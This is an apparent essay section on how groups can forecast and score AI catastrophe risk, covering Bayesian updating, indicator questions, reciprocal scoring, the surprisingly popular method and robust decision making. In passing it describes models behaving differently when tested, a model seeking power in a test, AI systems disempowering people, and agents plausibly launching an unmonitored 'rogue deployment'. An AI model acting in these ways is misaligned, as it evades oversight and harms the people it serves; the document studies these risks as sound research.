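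Testers can try to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes having the new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that, without data from real use, nobody can confirm how well a measure of test awareness works. By the time those data exist, people are already relying on the model.

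### From a checked part to the overall estimate

A model's bad behavior in a test can affect an estimate of catastrophe risk only through further steps. The model may behave the same way in real use, later and more capable models may do so too, developers may fail to prevent it, and the result may be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. A group can check the test result directly and can check the model's behavior in real use with data from that use. The other steps are forecasts about systems that nobody has built and about what people will do.

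The first step, a benchmark, can also be missing. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have none because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing, and that these could become dangerous in stronger models. People worried about a catastrophe are likely to be worried about exactly these failures. Other failures may appear only during work that lasts for days, so testing for them would be slow.

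People who accept the same demonstration can still disagree about how much it should change their estimate of the risk. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his four steps multiply to 13.5%, including 40% for the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than power-seeking ones. Two forecasters could accept all four probabilities and agree that a current model sought power during a test, yet disagree about how much that result should change them.

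One forecaster thinks there was a 90% chance of finding such a model if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, she should raise the 40% to

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 67%,

which takes her overall estimate to about 22.5%. The other also says 90% if the claim is true, but he thinks there was an 80% chance of finding such a model even if it is false, since early systems have all sorts of faults that developers later fix. His 40% rises only to about 43%, and his overall estimate to 14.5%. They started with the same figures and saw the same failure, and now they are eight points apart. The transcript can't show either of them how often such failures would turn up in a world where safe systems are easy to build.

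## Substitutes for a score that nobody can read

The two forecasters who drew different conclusions from the same test failure can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right. They could agree to judge each other by something they can check sooner, such as forecasts of nearer events or predictions of what other forecasters will say. Researchers have proposed several such substitutes, and a group can get a score from most of them within days or years. It is harder to show that an answer that scores well on a substitute is also a good answer to the original question.

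### Questions that resolve soon

An indicator question is a question about the near future whose answer should change people's views of the distant future. One of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find dangerous abilities in AI systems by 2030. These are the two groups' median answers:

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
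| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 25% | 1% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The worried group's estimate would hardly move whether or not the finding was made, and the finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold but leave it low. An observer who trusts both groups equally could learn more. The worried group considers the finding 25 times as likely as the sceptics do, so by Bayes' rule it would raise her confidence in that group from 50% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96%. Her own estimate of the risk, an average of the two groups' estimates weighted by her confidence in each, would rise from about 12% to 24%. Without the finding, her confidence in the worried group would fall only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43%, and her estimate to about 10%. She would put the chance of this less informative result at 87%.

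She assumes that the group with the better forecast for 2030 also understands 2100 better. The 2022 tournament showed no such link, although its 38 resolved questions covered many topics and were not chosen for their bearing on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules do well on ordinary questions but would never predict an unprecedented catastrophe. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide.

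Better questions help to some extent. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight strong forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A question would score 100% if its answer was as informative as being told whether extinction would happen. The best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%.

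A sceptic can't expect much more than this from any question. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an answer that would raise her estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest another way to rate indicator questions, which they call the Evidence Ratio. In simplified form, it is

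|average forecast if yes − average forecast if no| / average spread between forecasters.

A question scores well if its answer would change the forecasts a lot and bring the forecasters closer together. The question of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores about zero, because nobody's estimate of AI risk depends on it. But a question can also score well because all the forecasters share a mistaken idea of what its answer would mean.

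Indicator questions give near-term forecasts a score that everyone can read. The score arrives only when the questions resolve, not when the forecasts are proposed, as the models require. How the indicator relates to the catastrophe remains a matter of judgment.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a score that is available almost immediately. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and wins a larger prize the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at its median should be her best guess at the truth.

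The forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard and that the others know this. They also assume that forecasters who work hard expect other hard workers to reach the same answer. That expectation is doubtful for AI catastrophe risk, where two groups of hard-working forecasters ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

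The method did well in a test on questions whose answers could be checked. About 1,300 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. Some could win a bonus for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some in a random draw. Their median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered people's whole range of forecasts.

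Teams can agree closely and still be wrong. In another study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of these rankings, such as the low place for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to a stay-at-home order, which the teams thought was the most effective single policy. The forecasters were also far too optimistic about the pandemic. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

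Reciprocal scoring may also discourage the contribution that makes a diverse group valuable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of something is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, and her penalty grows with the square of each distance, her best answer is

(1 × 10% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 3.25%.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem for private information, and recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help more with a fact that anyone could look up than with a way of thinking that few people share. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though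 the difference averaged only 15%.

Reciprocal scoring gives everyone a shared scale they can read within days, but it measures closeness to other people's opinions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that two teams may converge on a shared misconception, and they call such scores a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard. The tournament used the method for its long-range questions, and the specialists and superforecasters still finished far apart on AI.

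### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can be wrong while a better-informed minority knows that most people will disagree with it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* to find the right answer without an answer key. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

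An account from MIT illustrates the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't, because the city is famous. Everyone knows both percentages, starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and then gets some evidence of their own.

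Someone whose evidence leads her to say yes is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% sure that yes is right, so she predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone who says no gives yes only a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance of being right, and predicts that 66% will say yes.

| | If yes is right | If no is right |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 76.8% | 73.2% |

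Most people say yes in both cases, so a majority vote can't distinguish them. People's predictions of the share who will say yes always fall between 60% and 90%, because nobody is certain which case is real. If no is right, fewer people say yes than the group predicted, and "no" is the surprisingly popular answer. According to MIT, the method made 22.2% fewer errors in the researchers' tests than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

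Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum (2004), uses the same idea to reward people for honest answers. One part of each person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share of people who gave her answer to the predicted share (a geometric mean of everybody's predictions). If no is right in the example, people who said no score log₂(0.40 / 0.262) ≈ 0.61 and people who said yes score about −0.28. The other part rewards accurate predictions of how people will answer. Answering honestly gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest, because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do.

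Both methods assume a common prior. In the example, everyone starts with the same odds and the same two percentages, 90% and 60%. This is roughly plausible for a familiar mistake about a state capital. For AI catastrophe risk, people would have to agree on how many forecasters would give a high estimate if the world were dangerous and how many if it were safe. No one has observed both kinds of world, and the worried and sceptical groups began with very different priors.

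If the assumption fails, the method may measure how well people predict each other's answers. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasters say that the risk is above 5%, and the other 60 predict that 35% will say so. If the 40 correctly predict 40%, the average prediction is 37%, and "above 5%" is surprisingly popular. If they overestimate their support and predict 60%, the average is 45%, and "below 5%" is surprisingly popular instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Such an overestimate is plausible, since the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate how high other people's forecasts were.

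When its assumptions hold, the method restores more than reciprocal scoring, because the group can identify the correct answer and not just the common one. It also needs no record of earlier forecasts, which makes it attractive for unusual questions. However, the group can't use the method to check whether its members share a prior.

### Policies that hold up under many models

A group that can't agree on the risk can score policies instead. In robust decision making, which Lempert and other RAND researchers developed for decisions under deep uncertainty, analysts test a proposed policy in many models of the future, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise the policy. They often score a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy would.

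Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, a light safety rule costs 4 units and cuts the risk by a quarter, and a strict rule costs 20 units and halves it. If the risk is 3%, the expected loss is 30 units with no rule, 4 + 22.5 = 26.5 with the light rule and 20 + 15 = 35 with the strict one. The regrets are therefore 3.5, 0 and 8.5.

| Policy | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% | Worst regret |
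|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 3.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Light rule | 3.75 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Strict rule | 19.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 19.5 |

The light rule has the smallest worst regret, and people can agree on this without agreeing on the risk, but they do have to agree on which risks to include. If a worried member adds a 20% risk to the list, the light rule's worst regret rises to 34, and the strict rule wins. If a sceptic persuades the group to drop everything above 3%, having no rule wins narrowly. They also need to agree on costs, because if a catastrophe cost only 100 units, having no rule would be best in all three columns.

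Once the group has agreed, it can score any new proposal as soon as it is made. One member might suggest a rule that starts light and becomes strict if tests reveal a certain kind of failure. If the rule stayed light at the two lower risks, and became strict early enough to hold the loss at a 10% risk to 73 units, its worst regret would be 3.75, and everyone could see that it beat the other three. This would restore the readable-on-proposal condition for policies, but only relative to the group's own list of futures, and the group would still have to judge whether the warning would come in time.

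### Criteria agreed in advance

People can also avoid some arguments by deciding what will count before they know the answer, so that nobody can later change the criteria to suit a favourite conclusion. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions is whether AI systems will take power away from people by 2030. It resolves as yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for over a year.

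Like a shared definition of catastrophe, fixed criteria restore the same-scale condition if everyone accepts them, but they may still be the wrong criteria. The two engineers who ranked engines by cheapness, for example, could have written that rule down in advance. A provisional vote on the scale wouldn't solve this, because the group has no outcome that would give it reason to reconsider.

People who disagree about AI risk can accept the same resolution of the METR question and still take it to mean different things. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. This resembles the finding that Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants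 to forecast, but a sceptic could reasonably point to the words "plausibly" and "minimal". Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who think AI is safe may expect most positive answers to be harmless cases that only technically meet the criteria. People who think it is dangerous will imagine something more alarming.

### Trusting the procedure instead of the answer

If a group can't judge an answer, it could judge how people reached it. A diverse group that shares evidence, argues honestly and then combines independent judgments seems to deserve trust, whatever number it produces. But Williams argues in *Does this democracy work?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2025) that a procedure's reliability is no easier to assess than the correctness of its decisions. He is writing about democracy, but a group that can't judge answers faces the same problem.

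Williams starts from an old puzzle about thermometers. A chemist needs an accurate thermometer to know the temperature of some water, but needs to know the water's temperature to check the thermometer. Similarly, people can know that an election produced the right decision only if they know the election was reliable, and they can check its reliability only if they know which decisions were right. He calls this the "fundamental problem of evaluation".

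Defenders of democracy usually try to escape the circle by examining what goes into the procedure. If voters meet the conditions of the Condorcet jury theorem, for example, a large majority is very likely to be right. But nobody can easily tell whether voters are right 51% or 49% of the time without knowing the right answers. In Williams's example, misleading claims in the Brexit campaign are a reason to trust the referendum result less, but they don't show that it was wrong. The claims may have changed too few votes to matter, or even pushed mistaken voters towards the right decision.

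Another option is to start from outcomes that everyone can judge. The philosopher David Estlund suggests that a procedure which avoids "primary bads", such as war, famine and economic collapse, is probably good at other decisions too. Williams replies that people disagree about which events belong on the list. Voters may also take unusual care to avoid disasters, so success at avoiding them may not carry over to ordinary decisions. A group judging AI catastrophe risk would have to infer in the other direction, from a good record on ordinary questions to reliability about a disaster.

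Williams prefers a "coherentist" solution, modelled on how chemists improved thermometers. They first noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter, and used this to build instruments. They then took the boiling point of water as a fixed point for a numerical scale. The instruments helped to show that the boiling point varied, so chemists switched to the temperature of steam. They never had a measurement beyond doubt, but they kept correcting their thermometers and their beliefs about temperature until the two fitted together. People could likewise use research on elections to revise their judgments of decisions, and research on decisions to revise their judgments of elections.

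He doesn't think this solves everything. Coherent judgments can still be false, and the public needs a reason to trust the experts who do the research. An evaluation can also change what it evaluates, since people who hear that their democracy works badly may vote less carefully.

The procedure-first view has a good answer to part of this. People can sometimes show that one procedure is better than another without knowing the truth. Whatever the right number is, the squared error of a group's average never exceeds the members' average squared error. Or suppose someone gives a 30% chance of a catastrophe and an 80% chance of no catastrophe. Changing these to 25% and 75% reduces the total squared error whether or not the catastrophe happens, from 1.13 to 1.125 if it does and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it doesn't. We can therefore know before 2100 that adding a check for such mistakes improves a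 procedure.

Williams's argument is stronger against claims about how reliable a procedure is overall. The better of two procedures may still be far from the truth, and someone deciding whether the risk is above 1% needs to know how far. Coherentism doesn't supply this information either. Chemists could boil water as often as they liked, but forecasters have had only one batch of resolved questions from the tournament and must wait until 2030 for the next. Worried and sceptical forecasters can also each hold consistent views about AI, the evidence and whom to trust, so both may pass a test of coherence.

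### What a group regains by agreeing on a substitute

Hong and Page's theorem doesn't depend on what the value function measures. If a group adopts a substitute score S that every member can read correctly, and the theorem's other conditions hold for S, then a large enough random group will beat copies of the best individual at finding the answer with the highest S. This doesn't show that the random group will also do better on the score that S replaces.

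How much of the diverse group's advantage carries over to the true value V depends on how closely the substitute score S follows V. If S and V are standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer that scores S has an expected true value of ρ × S. If the diverse group finds an answer that scores half a standard deviation higher than the able group's, its expected true advantage is 0.5ρ, or 0.3 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.6. With no correlation, the better search brings no expected gain, and with a negative correlation, it leads to an answer with a lower expected true value.

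Researchers can estimate the correlation for some substitutes. Chen and colleagues tried their agents' best safety methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which partly tested whether a high score meant more than skill at the original tests. Nobody can run an equivalent check on estimates of AI catastrophe risk, because it would need a set of catastrophe forecasts with known outcomes.

The substitutes also differ in whether they give a group anything to search for. Reciprocal scoring rewards accurate predictions of other people's opinions, so a member who thinks differently may score lower by saying so. The surprisingly popular answer comes from comparing the group's answers with its predictions of those answers, so members can't improve one another's answers step by step.

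Indicator questions and policies come closer to Hong and Page's model. People from different fields can propose new questions, and the group can rank them by how much their answers would change its forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues got better questions by this measure from their interviews, but they didn't compare a diverse group with a high-ability one. Once a group has agreed on the costs and the list of possible futures, it can also improve a policy in stages, as with the rule that starts light and becomes strict. If what actually happens isn't on that list, even the best policy the group found may do badly.
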